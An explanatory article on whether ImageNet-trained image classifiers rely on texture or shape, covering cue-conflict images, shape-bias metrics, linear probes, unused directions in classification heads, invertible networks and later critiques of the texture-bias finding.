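# Object shape that can be decoded from image classifiers but does not decide their answers

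## The networks, the images and the measures

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture. For most of the 2010s the best ones were convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When an object has the shape of one class and the surface texture of another, these networks tend to name the texture's class, although some researchers dispute that interpretation of the tests. In other experiments, a very simple classifier trained on the same networks' internal activity could often identify the shape. Both findings are based on a few networks, one widely used set of artificial images and a handful of measures.

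### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. Each filter thus produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. Training sets all the weights. The network sets negative values in the maps to zero (ReLU, for rectified linear unit), and the next layer runs its filters over the resulting stack of maps. Between some layers, pooling shrinks the maps by summarising neighbouring values; max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations, and the full list of them is the layer's representation of the image.

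The network now known as AlexNet is the simpler of the two that matter most here. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. It has five convolutional layers, with max pooling after the first, second and fifth. The output of the third pooling step, called pool3, is a stack of 256 small maps in which each value still belongs to a particular region of the image. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before. The first two, called fc6 and fc7 because they come after the five convolutional layers, have 4,096 units each. The last produces 1,000 scores, one per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

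ResNet-50 is deeper and has a different final stage. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built it from blocks with shortcut connections. Each block computes a function F(x) of its input x and outputs F(x) + x, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The last block outputs 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, or 100,352 numbers. Global average pooling replaces each map with the mean of its 49 values, and a single linear layer turns the resulting 2,048 numbers into the 1,000 class scores. The averaging keeps the overall amount of each feature but discards its position on the grid. This loss probably matters for shape, so Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examine the stages before and after pooling separately, as "pre-pool" and "post-pool".

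The classification head is the last layer or layers of a network, which turn a representation into class scores. In ResNet-50 the head is the one linear layer; in AlexNet, counting from pool3, it is all three fully connected layers. A head is one example of a readout, which is any function that takes a representation and returns an answer. Researchers can train other readouts on the same representation while the network is frozen, meaning that its own weights stay fixed.

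### Images with the shape of one class and the texture of another

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a correct answer does not show which of them the classifier relied on. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues therefore made images in which the two conflict (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). Their best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. Its top answer for the composite was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, followed by indri (a lemur) and black swan.

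The composites, called cue-conflict images, are made with neural style transfer. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced this technique in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to render photographs in the style of famous paintings. It requires a convolutional network that has already learned to recognise objects.

1. Pass the content image (here the cat) through the network and record the feature maps at one fairly deep layer. These capture which things are in the picture and how they are arranged.
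2. Pass the style image (the elephant skin) through the same network. At several layers, take every pair of filters, multiply their activations at each position and add up the products over all positions. The resulting table is called a Gram matrix. Because the sum runs over positions, the table records which features occur together and drops their layout.
3. Start from an image of white noise. Measure how far its feature maps are from the cat's and how far its Gram matrices are from the elephant skin's, add the two errors with chosen weights, and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to bring the total down.

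The result is a compromise because, as Gatys and colleagues point out, content and style cannot be completely disentangled, and usually no image matches both targets perfectly. Some contours of the texture source can survive in the finished picture, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) collects visible examples of this from the cue-conflict set. Hermann and colleagues also caution that style transfer uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the images are not independent of the kind of network they are used to test.

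The standard set uses 16 everyday classes: five kinds of animal (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, clock and keyboard). Geirhos and colleagues chose 160 photographs of single objects on a white background for the shapes, ten per class, and 48 images for the textures, three per class. The animal textures are patches of fur or skin. Most manufactured objects have no characteristic surface, so the texture image for "bottle", for example, is a picture crowded with bottles. The set includes only source images that four networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, all classified correctly, because a failure on the composite would otherwise be impossible to interpret.

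All combinations of the sources would give 7,680 images. To keep the set short enough for a volunteer to finish in one session, the researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the two classes are the same (a bicycle with bicycle texture), so analyses normally use only the 1,200 in which they conflict.

### Shape match, texture match and shape bias

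The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes and the images belong to 16, so the answers need translating. Hermann and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that fall under each of the 16, so that "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" both count towards "cat". Each image then has one of three outcomes: the network gives the class of the shape source, the class of the texture source, or some third class. Shape match is the share of images with the first outcome and texture match the share with the second. Shape bias compares them:

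shape bias = shape match / (shape match + texture match)

Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on central crops of the ImageNet photographs. Its shape match was 15.7% and its texture match 44.9%, which is roughly 188 answers by shape, 539 by texture and 473 by neither. Its shape bias is the shape match divided by the sum of the two matches, 15.7 / 60.6, or 25.9%. The network counts as texture-biased because its shape bias is below 50%.

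The formula leaves out those 473 images, so it is easy to read too much into the result. A network with a shape match of 1.57% and a texture match of 4.49% would have exactly the same shape bias while getting almost nothing right by either standard. A program that picked one of the 16 classes at random would score 6.25% on each match and have a shape bias of 50%, which would seem to show a perfect balance between shape and texture. A rise in shape bias can mean that a network gives more answers by shape, or only that it gives fewer by texture, so readers need both match rates to tell which.

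Papers also differ in how they average. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes the same ratio separately for each category and reports the median, which can differ from the ratio over the pooled images.

### Linear probes

Shape bias describes the output of the network's head. To find out what the earlier layers contain, researchers train a separate readout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the most common kind. They take the activations h of one layer and fit a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The score for each possible answer is therefore a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Training changes only W and b, not the network, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed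 at many points in it. They used probes to predict the classes that the network had learned, but noted that probes could predict any other label. The method has since spread beyond images. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true.

To probe for shape, researchers run the cue-conflict images through a frozen network, record the activations at a chosen layer, and train a probe to predict the class of the shape source regardless of texture. They separately train a second probe on the same activations to predict the class of the texture source regardless of shape.

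The probe has to be scored on images it was not trained on, because a linear classifier with enough inputs can memorise arbitrary labels. A 16-class probe on all 100,352 pre-pool activations of ResNet-50 has about 1.6 million weights, and Hermann and colleagues had about 716 images to train it on. They made five different splits of the data, each time holding out one shape source and one texture source and checking that every class still appeared in the training images. On average, 483 of the 1,200 images (40.3%) were held out.

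That figure is almost exactly the 40% that would result from holding out, in every class, each image that contains either the held-out object photograph (one in ten) or the held-out texture (one in three), since 1 − 9/10 × 2/3 = 40%. If the splits worked that way, most of the held-out images combined a new texture with an object photograph that was already in the probe's training data with other textures. Recognising such an object is easier than recognising one from a new photograph.

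Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 1/16, or 6.25%, with 16 equally common classes. On 483 images, guessing would usually score within about two percentage points of that, so a probe that scores 8% could be guessing, while 30% is clearly above chance. A property is decodable from a layer when a probe of a stated kind, trained on stated data, predicts it above chance on held-out images. The definition specifies the probe and the data because changing either can change the result for the same layer.

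### What "shape" refers to

"Shape" has several meanings in this literature, and researchers do not always state which one they measured. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the silhouette, the object's outer boundary in the flat image, from object shape, the full set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including inner edges. They define texture as any region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a crowd of bottles can be a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

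Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define shape and texture differently. They separate global shape, the outline of the whole object, from local shape, the contours of its parts, and also count the spatial arrangement of the parts as shape information. They disrupt global shape by cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. By their account, the "texture" in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and bits of contour, so an answer that Geirhos and colleagues count as texture may depend partly on local shape. This is one of their reasons for rejecting the conclusion that the networks are biased towards texture.

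In the probing experiments, "shape" is a label, namely the class of the photograph that supplied the content. A probe is scored on how well it predicts that class from the activations, and it can use anything in them that correlates with the class. That could be the object's outline, a part such as a wheel or an ear, or the fact that knives are long and thin and leave most of the frame empty. Hermann and colleagues use the label more broadly in two other sets of images. In one, the shape is a large letter made of many copies of a small letter. The other consists of photographs degraded by noise, blur or fog, with the type of degradation treated as the texture and the ImageNet class as the "shape". A result about one of these senses of shape may not hold for the others.

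### The puzzle

The ResNet-50 in the worked case gave the shape class for 15.7% of the conflict images. Hermann and colleagues also trained probes on that network's frozen activations, and the probes recovered the shape class far more often. Unlike the network's own head, the probes were trained on cue-conflict images with shape as the correct answer. The dispute is over how much of the gap comes from shape information that the network carries but its head doesn't use, and how much comes from what the probes learned in training.

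## How information can be in a layer without deciding the output

A linear head with fewer classes than input features discards part of its input. ResNet-50's standard ImageNet head maps 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on its output.

### Directions that cannot affect the answer

Like a linear probe, the head computes its scores from the representation h as z = Wh + b, here with one row of weights in W and one constant in b for each of the 1,000 classes. If w_i is the row for class i, that class gets the score w_i · h + b_i, and it beats class j when

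(w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) > 0

The representation therefore affects the comparison only through the difference between two rows. The softmax probabilities depend on the same differences, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies every exponential by a common factor, which cancels in the division.

The difference between any two rows can be computed from their differences with the last row, since w_i − w_j = (w_i − w_1000) − (w_j − w_1000). There are 999 differences with the last row, so all the differences span at most 999 dimensions. The representation has 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors perpendicular to every difference form a space of at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 dimensions. Adding any vector from that space to h changes all 1,000 scores by the same amount, so the ranking and the probabilities stay the same.

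*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) gives a closely related count. When a layer has more inputs (K) than outputs (M), its null space, the set of directions in which the input can change without changing any score, has K − M dimensions. For ResNet-50's head, that is 1,048. The count above is one higher because it also includes the direction that shifts all the scores equally.

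Even that last direction can carry information about the image. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) changed the brightness of photographs and fitted the constant that best mapped the new scores back onto the old ones. In a ResNet-152 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, the constant rose steadily with brightness. The overall level of the scores reflected the picture's brightness, although that level cannot influence the answer. The relationship was much weaker in an ordinary ResNet-152.

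By the same count, AlexNet's fc7 has at least 3,097 such directions out of 4,096. ResNet-50 has at least 99,353 out of 100,352 before pooling, because global average pooling is itself a weighted sum and does not increase the number of differences the head can use.

The guarantee does not hold when a network has fewer features than classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, discuss ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which relates image patches to one another by attention instead of convolution. It has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its head can respond to all 768 features. They add that the network's confidence in its top answer is still a single number. Around any given image, small feature changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave that number unchanged to a first approximation, though these directions vary from image to image.

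Counting dimensions also doesn't show that anything interesting varies in them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) offer some evidence in *ViM* that something does. For an ImageNet network called BiT, they measured the angle between each image's representation and the space spanned by the head's weights. The angle alone separated pictures of textures from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 95.5%, meaning that in a random pair with one picture from each set, the texture picture had the larger angle 95.5% of the time. The part of the representation outside that space evidently differs between the two kinds of picture. However, the angle depends on the lengths of both the part inside the space and the part outside it, and telling a texture picture from a photograph is a much coarser task than telling a cat's shape from an elephant's.

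### A layer with two numbers

Suppose a layer outputs only a texture coordinate t and a shape coordinate s, each +1 for elephant and −1 for cat. The head's elephant score minus its cat score is 4t + s, so the classifier's answer is "elephant" when 4t + s is positive and "cat" when it is negative.

An ordinary photograph of an elephant (t = +1, s = +1) gives +5 and one of a cat gives −5. The cat-shaped elephant (t = +1, s = −1) gives +3, so the head answers "elephant", but a linear probe with a weight of 0 on t and 1 on s recovers the shape of all three without error. A plain cat silhouette has no texture (t = 0, s = −1), so it gives −1 and the same head answers "cat".

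With two classes and two features, one direction cannot affect the answer. Moving along it raises t by 1 while lowering s by 4, so 4t + s stays the same. This direction mixes texture and shape. A step along s has 16/17 of its squared length in this direction, but the remaining 1/17 is enough to decide how a silhouette is classified. Finding that much of a property lies in directions with no effect on the answer therefore does not prove that the property itself has no effect.

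### Three meanings of "unused"

A network uses a piece of information if changing only that information in the representation would change the output. By this definition, information can be unused in at least three different ways, and a probe decodes it perfectly in all of them.

In the simplest case, shape has no effect because its weight is zero. If the score difference is 4t, changing s does not change it on any image.

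Shape can also have a small weight, so that texture outweighs it whenever the two conflict, as in the head with 4t + s. If a researcher flips s in the cat-shaped elephant from −1 to +1, the score difference rises from +3 to +5 and the probability of "elephant" from 95.3% to 99.3%, but the answer stays the same. Whether the head counts as using shape on that image depends on whether "output" means the probabilities or the top answer. On the silhouette, which has no texture, shape decides the top answer as well.

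Redundancy is a separate case, in which even a cue with a large weight can go unnoticed. Suppose the head computes 2t + 3s, which weights shape (s) more heavily than texture (t), so it classifies an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture as a cat. In ordinary photographs t and s agree, so setting s to zero leaves 2t, which always has the right sign. A researcher who erased shape and tested the network on ordinary photographs would find no loss of accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the network did not use shape.

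| Elephant score minus cat score | Cat-shaped elephant | Cat silhouette | Cat photograph with s set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4t | +4, elephant | 0, tie | −4, cat |
| 4t + s | +3, elephant | −1, cat | −4, cat |
| 2t + 3s | −1, cat | −3, cat | −2, cat |

Silhouettes distinguish the first head from the second, but images with conflicting cues don't, because both heads have a shape bias of zero. Erasing shape from ordinary photographs doesn't distinguish any of the three heads.

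The result of a test also depends on how the feature is changed. If the output is 4t + s, where t is texture and s is shape, setting t to zero in an ordinary photograph leaves the answer correct, which would make even texture look dispensable, but flipping the sign of t reverses the answer. Real layers are harder to test because they have no separate coordinate for shape, so changing shape and nothing else is technically difficult.

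### What a layer can add

Each layer is a fixed function of the layer before it. Two identical images produce identical activations, so no layer can contain anything about an image that its pixels lack. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality:

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By this measure, the raw pixels already contain the object's shape, as does any reversible scrambling of them. Even an untrained network can pass on enough of this information for a probe to decode the shape.

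It therefore takes little for information to be present in a layer. In language models, its presence is almost guaranteed. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard training conditions, different prompts lead to different final internal states with probability one. The state then contains every property of the prompt, whether or not the model uses it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the difficulty is in recovering the prompt from the state efficiently.

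Layers change how easily a limited readout can extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a reader with realistic computing power can use that information only after the message has been decrypted.

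Their alternative measure first fixes a family V of permitted readouts, for example all linear ones. Each readout f takes an input X and assigns a probability f[X](Y) to the correct answer Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach (strictly, the infimum):

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best prediction made without any input, written ∅:

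I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

With 16 equally common shape classes, the best prediction without input gives each class a probability of 1/16, for a loss of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the best linear probe on a layer reduces the average loss to 1.5 bits, that layer has 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 bits of linearly usable information about shape. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

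A layer can contain all the information needed to determine shape even when a linear probe can use none of it. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and the shape is "elephant" when their product is +1 and "cat" when it is −1. The pair determines the shape, so the layer contains one bit of information about it. Yet the best linear probe under this loss always assigns 50% to each answer, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the product ab, the usable information rises to one bit while the total stays the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap for any property that a layer encodes in a strongly nonlinear form.

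Researchers have to estimate the measure from a limited number of images. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as the number of images grows and widens with the complexity of the family. The bound is therefore loose for the probe on ResNet-50 before pooling, which has many weights and few training images, so the probe's score on held-out images is a more trustworthy guide.

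The choice of family also affects what a gap between probe and head can mean. After pooling in ResNet-50, the two belong to the same family because both are linear functions of the same 2,048 numbers. They differ only in their weights, so a linear head with other weights could decode anything the probe decodes. Before pooling, a probe can give each of the 49 positions in a feature map its own weight, while the head receives only the average over those positions. If the probe relies on where a feature occurs, no weights in the head could reproduce its answer.

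A linear probe can also miss information that a network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer with a nonlinear head to do division modulo 97. In one run, the head was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same internal states was right about 20% of the time. That is well above chance (about 1%), so the answer counts as decodable, but the probe missed most of what the network was using. In other runs, the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded.

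### Networks that lose nothing

An ordinary convolutional network may discard information at several stages, so it is hard to tell whether information that doesn't affect the output was lost or ignored. Invertible networks rule out loss. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one for ImageNet. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and y, and outputs y and x + F(y), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. Computing F(y) from the first output and subtracting it from the second recovers x, so F itself need not be reversible. Instead of max pooling, the network moves the values at neighbouring positions into additional feature maps.

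Running this network backwards from its last convolutional layer restored ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three in a million. Its top answer was wrong on 26.7% of the validation images, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A larger version with 181 million weights matched the ResNet-50's error rate. A network can therefore classify well without discarding information.

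The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the averaged activations of each block, using 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose with depth, much as it did in a ResNet. No block of the invertible network can add or lose information, so accuracy rose only because the class information became easier to extract by averaging the activations and applying a linear classifier.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) also removed the final averaging and linear layer. The last layer of their network has as many numbers as the image. A fixed group of 1,000 serves directly as the class scores, and the others have no effect on the answer. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 149,528 of the 150,528 numbers would have a weight of exactly zero. The network had an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, slightly better than a ResNet-18.

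Because the network is invertible, the researchers could combine the class scores of one image with the unread numbers of another and compute the image that would produce both. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first, so almost any content could go with any answer.

To measure how much information the unread part held, they then trained a small nonlinear classifier on only the unread numbers, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It got 0.34% of the test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores. That difference is too small to matter, but the unread part was at least as informative about the digit as the part that decided the answer.

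To test whether standard networks behave the same way, the researchers adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 steps until its scores from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet approximately matched those of another image. The adjusted image again kept its original appearance. This evidence is weaker than the result for the invertible network, because a search over pixels can exploit the network's sensitivity to tiny, meaningless changes as well as its indifference to large, meaningful ones. The researchers treat this sensitivity and indifference as complementary descriptions of one failure that differ in which image is the starting point.

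They concluded that the scores contain only a small fraction of the information that people use to tell the classes apart. Teterwak and colleagues found more information in the scores. They trained an image generator to reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel photographs from only the 1,000 scores of a ResNet-152, and it recovered colours, textures, backgrounds and usually the recognisable object. It often got left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects wrong. With the adversarially trained version of the network, the reconstructions stayed faithful to the photographs even when the classifier had named the wrong class.

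The two results are compatible. The generator worked with natural photographs, in which the scores vary with many visual details, and it had learned from ImageNet what photographs look like. Jacobsen and colleagues built images that break those regularities.

Results on adversarial training also hint that a layer can contain information that does not decide the output. Four people judged reconstructions from the adversarially trained ResNet-152 to be the closer match 76.5% of the time. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that such training can make classifiers more likely to keep their answer when the true class of an image has changed. These results come from separate experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive.

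Jacobsen and colleagues trace the unused information to the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. If z_s stands for the class scores, z_n for the unread numbers and y for the correct class, the information in the image x divides as follows:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Training increases the first term. Once the scores predict the class on the training images, the second term is close to zero for those images, and a second cue can add little. Likewise, in the two-number layer, shape adds nothing to texture as long as the two always agree.

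The researchers tested this on MNIST digits with textured backgrounds. During training, each digit had its own type of texture. At test time the pairing was random, so a network that used only texture would be right about 10% of the time by chance. A standard ResNet made no errors when the textures matched the digits, but was right on only 12.2% of images when the pairing was random. The invertible network reached 26.3%. Because it preserves all the information in the image, it still had the digit's shape, and its score suggests that shape had some influence but texture usually outweighed it. When the researchers added a training term that penalised class information in the numbers not used for classification, the invertible network's accuracy rose to 40.0%.

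## Behavioural tests of what the classifier relies on

Shape that a probe can decode may have no effect on the classifier's answer, may be outweighed by texture, or may be redundant with texture. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by altering pictures and recording how the answers change. An alteration rarely changes only one thing in the representation, and much of the dispute over texture bias is about what else changed.

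### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues began with pictures in which shape and texture cues did not conflict. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Both the networks and human volunteers recognised almost all of the original photographs, greyscale versions and texture images. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on outlines from an edge detector. But the networks had not trained on pictures like these, so either unfamiliarity or missing texture could explain the failures. The researchers then used style transfer to create pictures that had conflicting cues but were closer to ordinary photographs.

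Ten volunteers classified all 1,280 images in the cue-conflict set. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. The volunteers then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

Among the answers that matched either shape or texture, people chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. It also differs between trained copies of the same network. For the AlexNet that Hermann and colleagues trained, it was only 28.2%.

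### Changing the training images

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized ImageNet to test whether the design of the networks forces them to prefer texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had the right class among its top five answers for 16.4% of the repainted images. One trained on the repainted images reached 79.0%, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict set was 81%.

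A comparison with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose features each cover only a small window of the image, helps to explain the change. A BagNet with windows of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% on Stylized ImageNet, even after training on it. Small patches are enough to classify many ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a network trained on those photographs has little need to combine distant contours.

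Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% without using stylised images. They added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training photographs, cropped them less severely and trained for longer. Shape match rose from 11.7% to 38.3% and texture match fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. Their sum barely changed, so the bias rose because shape answers replaced texture answers. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

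Convolutional networks can therefore learn to classify images by shape. But the retrained networks have different weights, so their behaviour doesn't show what the standard ResNet-50 does with the shape information it already has.

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture, because a convolutional network adds up local evidence from all positions and more of those positions support the texture class.

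*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the background directly by masking out the texture everywhere except inside the object. It also adjusted the shape-bias score for how well each network recognises shapes. With these changes to the test, the same 86 networks scored consistently higher. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as that from training on stylised images. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker texture bias when they used object silhouettes filled with texture on a white background instead of style-transfer images. They considered the silhouette images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in them.

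The shape and texture cues are also imperfectly separated and unequal in strength. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* compared how well networks recognised each class from the stylised images, from silhouettes and from edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, not silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images may consist mostly of local contours. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with the shape measures, which suggests that the texture cue contains contours too. In some images one cue obscures the other. For example, elephant skin obscures the shape of a keyboard, and a clutter of clocks obscures a bear's outline.

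The choice of classes adds to the problem. Researchers originally picked the 16 classes to test recognition of degraded images, so many are large, rigid objects with clear outlines and plain surfaces.

These flaws also affect the human figure of 95.9%. When 22 people were asked to name both cues in the standard images, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time, and they often disagreed with one another about the texture. Burgert and colleagues add that the icons on the original response screen showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased unsure volunteers towards shape.

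Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of ten volunteers to ignore shape and name the texture. They still mostly gave shape answers, and the researchers concluded that people find shape very hard to ignore. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this group named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. People may well find shape hard to ignore, but the volunteers probably also couldn't recognise many of the textures at that speed.

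The networks, by contrast, gave the texture class far more often than people who were trying to give it. Their preference for texture on these images is real, but the flaws undermine using it to make a general claim about how much weight the networks give to shape.

### What the ratio hides

Because shape bias is a ratio, it does not show how often a network recognises either cue. In an example from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy and a model with 80% shape accuracy and 20% texture accuracy both have a shape bias of 80%.

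The usual scoring also restricts the answers to the test's 16 classes. Suppose a network ranks rabbit first and cat second for an image with the shape of a cat. If rabbit is not one of the 16 classes, the scoring records "cat" and credits the network with recognising the shape. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 20% on shape and 30% on texture with restricted classes, but 4% and 21% with all 1,000 classes allowed. Most of the shape answers credited in the restricted test were therefore not the networks' first choice.

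The researchers' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by form, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that they recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberry and brain coral, with 300 source images each. To make a shape picture, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

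On these cleaner cues, the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture. Some of the improvement over 4% and 21% must come from the categories, which the researchers picked to be distinctive. The shape and texture figures also come from different objects, so the 17-point gap between them is not a reliable measure of preference. But the networks evidently recognise many objects from contours alone.

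To compare networks, REFINED-BIAS uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking. If the correct class for image i has rank r_i, then over N images

sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_N)

The correct class contributes 1 to the score if the classifier ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a low score on one cannot inflate the other.

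| Network | Shape bias, standard images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9-pixel windows | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

AlexNet has more than twice the shape bias of VGG-16 but is clearly worse at recognising clean outlines. Strong adversarial training more than triples ResNet-50's shape bias while lowering its sensitivity to both shape and texture. Training ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images does improve its recognition of outlines.

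The researchers also defend REFINED-BIAS because it registers a shift towards shape more consistently than the standard images do after the kinds of training they expected to produce one. This argument is weaker, since it assumes those expectations are correct.

### Removing one cue at a time

When cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network doesn't need that cue to classify ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore tested networks without conflicting cues. They weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 classes and measured how much accuracy remained.

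The 3-by-3 shuffle, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, disrupted global shape, and the 6-by-6 shuffle, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape. A bilateral filter, meant to weaken texture, averaged each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths out fine detail but mostly spares strong edges, because the colours on the two sides differ. Conversion to greyscale removed colour.

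Twenty people took the same test, but they chose from written class names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". Each person saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Information disrupted | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP vision transformer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
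| Global shape | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Local shape | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Texture | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 97.9 |
| Colour | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 99.9 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with weakened texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Training the same architecture for longer, with more varied images, more than doubled the local-shape figure. CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, came close to the human results in every row.

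Two choices in the experiment affect the numbers. First, an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the class a probability above 50%. Counting the network's top answer instead raises the local-shape figure for the basic ResNet-50 from 27.6% to 36.1%, but the order of the three main conditions stays the same. Second, most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

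The interpretation depends on what shuffling does to a picture. The 6-by-6 shuffle keeps contours within each piece, including small curves and corners. It breaks up anything wider than about 37 pixels, such as a wheel or a head in a close photograph, and scatters the parts. It can also break up coarse textures, and it puts pieces of the object next to pieces of the background.

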